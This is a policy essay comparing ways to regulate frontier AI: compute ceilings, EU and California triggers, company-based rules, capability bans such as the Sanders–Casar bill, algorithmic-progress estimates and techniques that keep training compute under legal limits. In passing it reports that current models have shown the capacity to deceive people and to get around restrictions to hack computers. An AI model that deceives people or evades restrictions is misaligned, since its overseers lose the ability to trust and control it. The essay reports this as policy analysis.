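Some risks arise within a company rather than from any one model. An employee might sabotage the software that monitors the company's AI, or steal a training method that would let others build a dangerous system cheaply. A supervisor who oversees the whole company can ask, before a training run begins, how it prevents this. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the most important purpose of regulation, at least for now, is to help governments and the public learn about such risks while the risks are still uncertain.

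The main weakness of their plan is that spending is also a proxy. A company can be dangerous without being rich, particularly if methods keep improving. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, the rate MIRI cites, a training run that costs a billion dollars today could cost less than $40 million in three years. A small company could then build a model as capable as today's best without spending enough to be supervised. An organisation that modifies someone else's published model might spend even less.

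The trigger also needs a definition of AI spending that distinguishes a chatbot developer from a carmaker working on self-driving cars. A developer might split its work among legally separate companies, though a law can add their figures together, as SB 53 does with affiliates' revenue. Accountants and tax authorities have more experience with these problems than anyone has with counting FLOP. Companies can also spend heavily on harmless work, but supervision would cost them much less than a ban.

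Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the selected companies would have to do. Their framework could require anything from publishing a safety plan to obtaining permission for each major training run, and could even include a ceiling for those companies alone. Deciding to regulate companies rather than models therefore does not settle whether to use scrutiny or prohibition, although people who argue for regulating companies usually favour scrutiny.

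SB 53's additional duties already depend on both a model's compute and the company's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea would in effect drop the compute test. The law would then cover Anthropic's smaller Claude models because of who made them.

### Banning dangerous abilities

Because compute is a flawed measure of danger, another option is to ban dangerous abilities directly. If people fear an AI that can help build a biological weapon or take control from humanity, a ban on those abilities would cover a small model that had them and still allow a large harmless one. Better training methods wouldn't weaken the ban.

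The Sanders–Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) is the most ambitious attempt at such a law in the United States. It defines "advanced" AI by a threshold of 10^25 operations, but that threshold applies only to the temporary pause and the charters that would follow. The permanent ban depends on what a system can do.

The bill's definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed during drafting. The definition in Sanders and Casar's summary, published when they announced the plan on 3 September 2026, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan reports that the text introduced on 23 September applies to systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A separate clause covers systems that could destroy or disempower humanity.

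The change from matching people to beating them could decide whether the ban covers models already in use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI with roughly human-level reasoning. If Brockman was right, Astra arguably already met the summary's definition.

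Under the later wording, a prosecutor would have to show that Astra was better than people at most tasks, and the outcome would depend on which people and tasks were chosen. The best current models write, translate and program better than the average adult. They might already be superintelligent in the bill's sense if they were compared with the average adult on written tests, but probably not if they were compared with a leading expert in each field on tasks that included running a long project without help. A court would have to choose between these readings unless the new Department of Artificial Intelligence set a standard first.

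The clause about destroying humanity does not require that comparison, but investigators would have to infer whether a system could do so from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers or designing weapons. The bill partly allows for this by also banning systems that show any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics".

These precursors are the part of the bill most likely to cover existing models. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first one the bill lists is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with that capacity, even for use inside a company.

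It is difficult to argue that no current model qualifies, because the sponsors' own press release stated that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the six traits. Reason also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

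A defence lawyer could reply that speeding up parts of the research is different from automating "the process", and that a doubling isn't "greatly" accelerating it. That argument might succeed for this trait, but it would be harder to make for the ban on systems with the capacity to deceive people, because today's models have plainly shown that capacity. Reason is therefore right that the bill, read literally, would outlaw the leading models already in use. The ban on possession could even apply to someone who had downloaded an open model, since the precursor test has no minimum size.

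The penalties make the vagueness more serious. They apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer could commit a crime by consciously ignoring a substantial risk that its model had a banned trait. Almost everyone who trains a large language model knows that it might be able to deceive people. With up to 20 years in prison at stake, many developers would stop well short of any ability that a prosecutor might object to.

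The sponsors may not intend anything so sweeping. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reported. Once the department had written its rules, companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and obtain final approval before releasing it. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. This suggests that some models could be altered and kept, although low test scores alone wouldn't prove that a capability was gone.

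ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, opposes a ban in principle. On the day of the announcement, before the sponsors had introduced the full text, its president, Daniel Castro, called the ban a "profound mistake" that would hold back medicine, science and productivity at a time when politicians say they want to lower costs for families. The objection applies equally to a compute ceiling. Supporters of a ban could answer that specialised systems such as AlphaFold would provide many of these benefits, but that is less persuasive for this bill than for a ban on superintelligence alone, because the precursor clause covers general-purpose models that researchers use now.

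In November 2026 Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republican support. S. 5493 uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. Drafters would have to distinguish an AI that designs its successor from one that merely helps an engineer write code. Companies already use AI to help write code every day, and the two cases differ mainly in how much of the work people still do.

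### How the rules would treat four models

The following cases show how the rules differ. In them, the company rule is a spending trigger of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, and the ability ban follows the precursor clause in S. 5493.

| Model | Ceiling at 10^24 | EU trigger | California trigger | Company rule | Ability ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large company's flagship, 9 × 10^26 FLOP | Forbidden | Full duties | Full duties | Covered | Depends on its traits |
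| A large company's efficient model, 5 × 10^25 | Forbidden | Full duties | No report required | Covered | Depends on its traits |
| A start-up's single huge run, 2 × 10^26 | Forbidden | Full duties | Report and incidents only | Probably not covered | Depends on its traits |
| A start-up's small model that can help design a biological weapon, 5 × 10^24 | Forbidden | None unless designated | None | Not covered | Forbidden |

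MIRI's ceiling stops all four models, including any that are harmless. Aguirre's compute ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would allow all four, and he would rely on licensing and liability to deal with the dangerous one. A high ceiling therefore loses much of the coverage that makes a low one attractive, though a low one has the serious drawback of blocking harmless models.

A trigger burdens society much less than a low ceiling, but it can't guarantee that nobody will build a dangerous model above the threshold. Its supporters have to trust the tests and the officials who act on the results. The EU's version is the fairer one to compare with a ceiling, because the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, while existing American laws don't let officials block a release.

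A company rule keeps costs low and covers efficient models from large developers, which compute thresholds increasingly miss, but it gives up most coverage of small developers. That trade-off is reasonable while the most capable models come from a handful of very rich companies. It gets worse as a given ability becomes cheaper to build, and a government would probably want some model-based rule as well by the time a start-up could afford to build a dangerous system.

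In theory, a capability ban has the best coverage, because it is the only rule in the table that forbids the start-up's weapon-capable model while allowing larger harmless ones. But the developer can't know before training whether the model will be legal, whereas under a compute ceiling an engineer can work this out in a minute. Under S. 5493, a cautious company would have to guess which scale of training might produce a forbidden trait and stay below it, so the ban would act as an unspecified ceiling.

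## How fast better methods erode a fixed limit

A compute ceiling gives developers certainty, but it gets looser every year even if nobody amends the law. Researchers keep finding better network designs, training methods and data, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model. This is called algorithmic progress, although better data accounts for much of it. Estimates of its speed range from less than 2 times a year to about 60 times.

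### Measuring algorithmic progress

A rate of 3 times a year means that the compute needed for a given test score falls by two-thirds each year. The most intuitive way to estimate the rate is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line to them. Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for models released between 2023 and 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. A weighted average of the lines gave 57 times a year, which he rounded to 60, while the median line gave 16. His best guess was 20, and he put an 80% chance on the true figure being between 2 and 200.

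Each line rests on only a handful of models, so one training run that used far more compute than it needed can distort it. Grok-3 was the first model to reach one of Scher's score levels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, a difference too large to come from a week's progress in methods. When a critic raised this problem, Scher removed Grok-3 and another suspect model. The average fell to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16.

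In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to 3, which is the figure MIRI cites. This estimate covers only pre-training. Ho has since acknowledged another weakness: the method treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he now guesses that efficiency grows about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

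A newer and much lower estimate comes from a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach (2026) compared the winning entries with GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. With the data and model size held fixed, the compute needed had fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year. When better data and better use of data were included, it had fallen by a factor of about 2.2 a year.

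### Why the estimates differ

These estimates partly measure different things. Scher's figure is for catching up, or how little computing power someone needs to match an existing model. Developers who are catching up can train on the output of stronger models, and they know the goal is achievable. His figure also includes reasoning models, which get some of their ability from extra computation when they answer. Ho's 2024 figure and Gundlach's leave out most of this.

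Some improvements also help large models much more than small ones. Ho describes an experiment by Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though that is a very long extrapolation. If it is roughly right, much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubled only about every 13 months, and that the switch to transformers accounted for nearly all of the gain.

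A fixed limit stops growth in scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that capabilities would eventually stagnate under such a limit in the extreme case where better methods pay off only with more compute. It adds that researchers facing a lasting limit might learn to make better use of small training runs.

Evidence from finished models also suggests that better methods erode a compute limit faster for modest capabilities than for frontier ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly 7-fold a year. At the frontier, however, compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance.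 A compute ceiling set in 2022 would probably have made the best models of 2025 much weaker, while models below the ceiling kept improving.

The rate also varies by subject. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used older models to predict the best scores that later ones could achieve with a given amount of pre-training. The predictions held up well on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics the achievable score kept rising. A fixed limit could therefore keep restraining some abilities after it has stopped restraining others. Nobody has measured the rate for the abilities that worry MIRI most.

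### How long a ceiling lasts

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

years = log 10 ÷ log r.

The table applies this to the main estimates. The last column shows how long it would be before a run of 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's ceiling, could match one that takes 10^27 FLOP today.

| Fall in compute needed each year | Time to fall tenfold | Time for 10^24 to match today's 10^27 |
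|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Gundlach, fixed data and model size) | 4.9 years | 15 years |
| 3 times (Ho's 2024 study) | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times (Ho's current guess) | 1 year | 3 years |
| 16 times (Scher's median) | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60 times (Scher's weighted average) | 7 months | 20 months |

MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, but even the slowest rate of improvement in the table would undermine a fixed ceiling much sooner. If methods improved 60-fold a year, the ceiling could be out of date before a new inspectorate was staffed.

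The faster rates probably overstate how quickly better methods would erode a worldwide ceiling, because nobody could lawfully build the larger models that now help smaller ones catch up. But smaller models could still learn from existing large ones, and none of the estimates fully captures progress in post-training. The faster rates are more relevant to a trigger such as the EU's, or to a ceiling in one country, because developers elsewhere would keep building larger models.

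### How much compute the research itself needs

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a tight enough limit might also slow algorithmic progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett tried to find out how tight it would have to be. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft agreement.

He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier models in each family. He chose these two because they were leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the total speed of the chips. Where a paper left out details, he sometimes got figures from its authors. The examples below convert his hardware figures into H100s.

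| Innovation | Purpose | Compute for the experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Cuts text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of the network | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.09 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step in the transformer | 6 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.5 |

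Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to check the result. Some did need many chips for a short test. A limit on total operations would not have stopped them, though a limit on hardware might have.

Barnett found that a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

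More than half of the innovations Barnett studied would have been possible within MIRI's proposed limits on unapproved training (10^22 FLOP) and unregistered chips (16 H100s). This is a difficulty for MIRI's proposal.

However, the experiments are getting bigger. Excluding those that used negligible compute, the compute used grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and the hardware by a factor of 2.1. Performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and MIRI's limits would then be an obstacle. But the growth may simply reflect how many chips researchers had. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments, abandon poor ideas sooner and look for methods suited to small models.

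Ho's method also underestimates the computing power that each innovation took, because papers rarely report failed experiments and he didn't count later work that tested an idea at larger scale. Those later tests could be important. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale" but not at large scale. Researchers under a ceiling might invent a better method without ever learning that it works for large models, though the ceiling would also prevent them from using it on large models.

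Barnett's sample leaves out post-training and anything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret. It also gives every innovation equal weight, so blocking half of them could remove much more or much less than half of the progress. For example, MIRI's agreement cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. The transformer's inventors ran their experiments on a single machine with eight chips from 2016.

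### Moving the ceiling

Supporters of a ceiling know that better methods would erode it, and the obvious remedy is to keep lowering it. Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would test the models that developers trained with approval and use the results to decide whether to change the thresholds.

If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 after two years and 4 × 10^21 after five, which is below the level at which MIRI would currently begin monitoring. The limit on unregistered hardware would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, or in 14 months if efficiency grew 10 times a year. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Lowering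 the ceiling can therefore work for a few years at most, unless algorithmic progress slows down.

Regulators could instead adjust for efficiency. If a developer's method needed only a third of the usual compute for a given result, each operation would count three times towards the limit. The law would then limit what researchers call effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods.

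Adjusting the limit for better methods would be fairer in principle but very difficult to calculate. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even within one company, after allowing for release dates, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. An industry-wide adjustment would be badly wrong for many models, and an individual one would require the developer to reveal its methods and the regulator to predict how well they work at full scale. Engineers could no longer tell in a minute whether a run was legal. The limits on pre-training loss that Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026 would avoid some of these problems, since loss reflects both compute and methods. But loss is known only once training is under way, and it doesn't reflect gains from post-training.

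### Restricting research

MIRI's main answer is to restrict the research itself. Article VIII of its agreement covers methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers training spread over many sites, better AI chips and better ways of making them. An international body would classify each kind of restricted research as "controlled", meaning governments monitor it, or "banned". Governments would have to prevent anyone from doing banned research, and could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

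Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They still think it is necessary, because an advance on the scale of the transformer could make the ceiling ineffective with little warning, and because an entirely different approach to AI might need very little compute. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) also thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

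Enforcement would focus on people. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The agreement's drafters think this is feasible because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress at the frontier. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

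Research is much harder to police than large training runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity, whereas the inventors of the transformer needed one machine. Someone could also come up with a banned idea without using a computer. Barnett's 2026 paper points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. Even a government with no secret programme would have trouble proving that it had none.

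The rules would also restrict free inquiry, since a lecturer could break them by explaining a training method to students. The line between general and applied research is hard to draw, because a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may work just as well for a chatbot. The international body could redraw that line at any time, so researchers couldn't be sure that work they started legally would stay legal.

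There are precedents for such rules, but the American ones don't settle whether the rules would be constitutional. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, The Progressive, that planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this doctrine violates the right to free speech. The government also restricted cryptography as a military technology until 1996. The Asilomar conference of 1975 is a more encouraging precedent. Biologists there voluntarily agreed to avoid a specific list of dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Article VIII is much broader, covering most of what AI researchers are trying to do.

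### When AI systems do the research

All these calculations assume that people do the research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments, a skill that determines how much a researcher can learn from a limited supply of chips. The test used eight open-ended problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as selecting training data. The AI being tested decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate coding model, the same one every time, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem.

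Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for the experts. Among leading models, this efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled roughly every three months since. The quality of the final results doubled about every 15 months throughout.

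The efficiency figure matters more for a ceiling because it means the same permitted chips can yield more discoveries. At 40% utilization, 40 hours on an H100 comes to about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, close to what the transformer's inventors used. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could complete nearly ten such attempts a day, although the AI directing the experiments would need computing power of its own, which TasteVal doesn't count. If experiments were the only limit on research, a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency would let a year of progress happen in about five months.

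The real effect is likely to be smaller, because TasteVal's problems can be scored quickly and clearly, and someone else has already decided that they are worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. But they found none in the human experts' submissions either, which makes this weaker evidence of a limit on the models' abilities. Most of both groups' work combined or adapted known methods, and a steady supply of such improvements is enough to erode a fixed legal limit.

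AI systems that can do research also weaken the case for relying on Article VIII. Officials can interview a few thousand engineers, but interviews reveal little if one person can direct many AI systems on a small cluster. MIRI's agreement would let people keep running existing models, partly because MIRI judged in August 2025 that those models didn't obviously seem capable of speeding up AI research very much. TasteVal makes that hard to assume of the models available in late 2026. If governments adopted the agreement now, they would probably also need the controls on running existing models that MIRI hoped to avoid.

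## Lawful ways to stay under a limit

Better methods let every developer achieve more within a compute limit. A company can gain further room by doing more of the work in ways that the law doesn't count. Such avoidance is legal, unlike training a model in secret, but it defeats the purpose of the limit.

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, explained in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024) why he expected this to happen. Compute is expensive, so AI developers want to use less of it whatever the law says, and a limit gives them another reason. Ball contrasted this with the Dodd-Frank Act, which sets different rules for American banks depending on their capital. Some banks may stay small to avoid the stricter rules, but most want to grow, whereas few companies want to spend more on computing.

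Ball acknowledged that the leading developers aim for massive scale. Erben and colleagues add that the industry has tended to use its efficiency gains to build larger models instead of cutting its total compute. A company competing to build the best model will therefore probably cross a trigger anyway, so Ball's argument applies mainly to its smaller competitors. Under a ceiling, though, no company can use its efficiency gains for a larger run, only to make the permitted model more capable.

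Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that would help a developer stay under a limit. They were writing about the EU's trigger and the one in US Executive Order 14110, but the techniques would work the same way under a ceiling.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Suggested legal repair |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of an existing model | No estimate | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
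| Using one model to train another | Up to about 10 times | Regulate the new model if its teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expanding a small model into a larger one | 20–76% | Lower the threshold by half, or by four-fifths to be cautious |
| More computation for each answer | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it |

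The savings are rough, because they come from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes.

### Further training

If a law forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP but measures each run separately, a company could train a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and later continue training it with the same amount. Both runs would be legal, although the model would have taken 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

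Lawmakers could simply add the runs together. Pistillo and Villalobos don't want to count all fine-tuning, because it is usually very cheap and extremely common. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They therefore looked for the smallest amount of further training that makes a detectable difference. In the data they used, a model's error varied by about 1% through chance, so they required an improvement of 2%. A standard scaling law then gives the necessary increase in compute:

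0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

This is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

The calculation assumes that extra training works about as well, per operation, as the original training did, but reinforcement learning can work much better. In October 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, the version of o1 that reasons for longest. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of very difficult science questions and 50% on hard competition mathematics, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. They thought the additional training had probably taken less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, in which case it would not have counted under the 15% rule.

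The compute figure is a guess, though the test scores were measured, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o. Some of the improvement came from o1 using more compute to answer each question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% and used about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training of its base model, enough to count under the 15% rule.

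Existing laws deal with much of this loophole. California's SB 53 adds the computing power a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to a model after the main pre-training run begins as part of the same model. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

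The Commission is more lenient when someone else modifies the model. An outside company takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission admits that few modifications are currently that large. If Epoch AI's guess is right, an outsider could make an improvement like the one from GPT-4o to o1 with far less compute than that. Five companies could also modify an open model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute. Together they would use one and a half times as much as the original developer, though none would exceed a third.

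Scher and colleagues would set a fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, which is much stricter for the largest existing models. The limit is about 2% of the computation used to train gpt-oss-120B, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used roughly six times the limit. But a developer could double the training of a small model that originally took 10^23 FLOP.

### Learning from a teacher

Researchers call a distilled model the "student" and the model it imitates the "teacher". Ordinary training text shows the student only which token came next. A teacher can also supply the probability it gave to every other possible token, so the student learns more from each example. Reinforcement learning has two related techniques. In "kickstarting", trained models demonstrate a task to a new model, which can surpass them. In "reincarnation", a developer uses an earlier model to speed up the training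 of its successor.

The evidence for a tenfold saving is mixed. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a kickstarted model that matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, and a distilled language model, MiniMA, that took a fiftieth of its teacher's compute. But in a direct comparison between distilled and ordinary models, the best distilled ones needed only 60% less compute for the same performance, a 2.5-fold saving. The saving depends on the goal. Reincarnation gave a 10- to 15-fold saving when the new model only had to match the old one, and a 2- to 5-fold saving when it had to do better. A worldwide ceiling would leave developers with old models as their best teachers. They could probably match those models with little compute, but surpassing them would take much more.

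If the law covered only models that a company sells, the company could also train a teacher model above a trigger, keep it for internal use and sell only the student model. A ceiling would make the teacher illegal, so the company would need one that predated the law or came from a country the law didn't cover.

Regulating every student whose teacher is above the threshold would prevent this, but it would also cover much ordinary work. Developers distil models mainly because small ones are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth. Lowering the threshold tenfold for all students is cruder still, since it would treat them equally harshly regardless of how strong their teachers are.

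### Model expansion

Developers can also enlarge a finished model by copying its parameters into part of a bigger network, adding new ones and training the result. The enlarged model learns faster than a network that starts from random parameters. In one experiment, expanded models needed about half the usual compute, and training the original small model used only 1% of the total.

The largest saving that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, 76%, came from an image model. The largest they list for a language model is about 60%, and most of the models in these experiments were tiny by current standards. If better methods triple efficiency each year, they would match even the 76% saving in only about 16 months.

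A more serious loophole exists if the law ignores the compute used to produce the copied parameters. A company could then keep enlarging a model while keeping each round of training below the ceiling. The European Commission counts that earlier compute. Erben and colleagues had recommended a looser rule for a model built from several existing ones, counting only the one that took the most compute. Under that rule, a model built from five others that took 9 × 10^23 FLOP each would count as 9 × 10^23, whereas the Commission would count at least 4.5 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues thought their method more practical and had no evidence of anyone exploiting it, but acknowledged that developers could use it to hide compute.

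### More computation for each answer

A developer can make up for less training by using more compute when the model answers, a stage called inference. The model can reason at greater length, or software can collect 1,000 answers from it and pick the best. On one programming test, making 1,000 times as many attempts improved the results as much as increasing training compute more than a hundredfold would have. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that most abilities stop improving after a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. In mathematics and programming the gains continue, and 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

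The method is expensive for a popular product. By their estimate, a typical model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs about 10^11 operations for each token it writes, and one trained with 10^26 needs about 10^12. Suppose a company trains the smaller model and gives it 1,000 times the usual inference, or 10^14 operations a token. It saves about 10^26 FLOP in training but spends about 10^14 more on every token:

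10^26 ÷ 10^14 = 10^12 tokens.

The saving is gone after a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. A service with hundreds of millions of users could reach that number within days. Someone who wants a few thousand very good answers, perhaps to design a weapon or a better training method, would never reach it.

At the top of Pistillo and Villalobos's range, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP, the most that MIRI's agreement would allow without approval, could match one trained with 10^26 on some mathematical or programming tasks. To do so, it would need about 10^16 operations a token, so a small, unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could produce a 1,000-token answer in about half an hour. This is an extreme extrapolation, and the method works only if software can recognise the right answer among a vast number of wrong ones. Many programming problems meet that condition, but few questions in biology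 or politics do.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference into its equivalent in training. If a developer gave a 10^24 model 1,000 times the usual inference, it would legally count as a 10^26 model. But users often decide how much inference to use. Someone who downloaded an open model could push it over the threshold without the developer knowing, by asking for 1,000 answers instead of one. Erben and colleagues leave such inference out of their count because it happens after the developer has finished. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves doubt that regulators could monitor the hundreds of smaller models involved.

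Aguirre's cap on running speed restricts inference, but it is far too high to close this loophole. A system running at the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s could generate a million tokens a second if each token took 10^14 operations.

No law yet makes a developer's duties depend on how much inference its model uses. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU's Act, the revoked American order and the UK's voluntary code do not account for inference. The thresholds in California's and New York's laws also count only training, as do those in S. 2938 and the Sanders–Casar bill. Future treaties may count inference, since *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports disagreement over whether a threshold should include it.

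### What the usual count leaves out

Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers point out that pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute when the EU drafted its Act. The usual method, which adds pre-training and post-training compute together, therefore missed little that mattered. It now leaves out more of the work that makes a model capable, even when a developer isn't trying to avoid a limit.

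A count of a distilled model's training compute can leave out the compute used to train its teacher, the larger model it learns to imitate. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. Counting only DistilBERT's own training would miss nearly all the compute behind those abilities.

Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much as all of pre-training, although Microsoft used an unusually large amount of synthetic text. Developers also use models to filter data and to build practice environments, with tasks, tools and marking schemes.

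In reinforcement learning, developers often train a separate reward model to score the main model's attempts. Training it may require generating millions of answers, and the quality of its scoring strongly affects what the main model learns. OpenAI's researchers partly credited a reward model for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Tools can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute, however training compute is defined. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, makes the underlying model much better at programming by connecting it to other software.

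The European Commission closes some of these gaps. A developer that trains on private synthetic data must count the compute used to generate all of it, including discarded samples. But the Commission excludes the compute used to train teachers and reward models, and to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. On a literal reading, a company could publish its synthetic data before training on it and avoid counting the compute used to generate it, which may be a large part of the total. Its competitors would get the data too, which may be enough to deter it. An industry submission asked the Commission not to count synthetic data at all, partly because developers seldom use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mix.

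The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A company could honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25. This hardly matters for a trigger, because the Commission can still designate a model that falls slightly below it. Under a ceiling backed by prison sentences, the same margin would determine whether someone had committed a crime.

### Counting everything upstream

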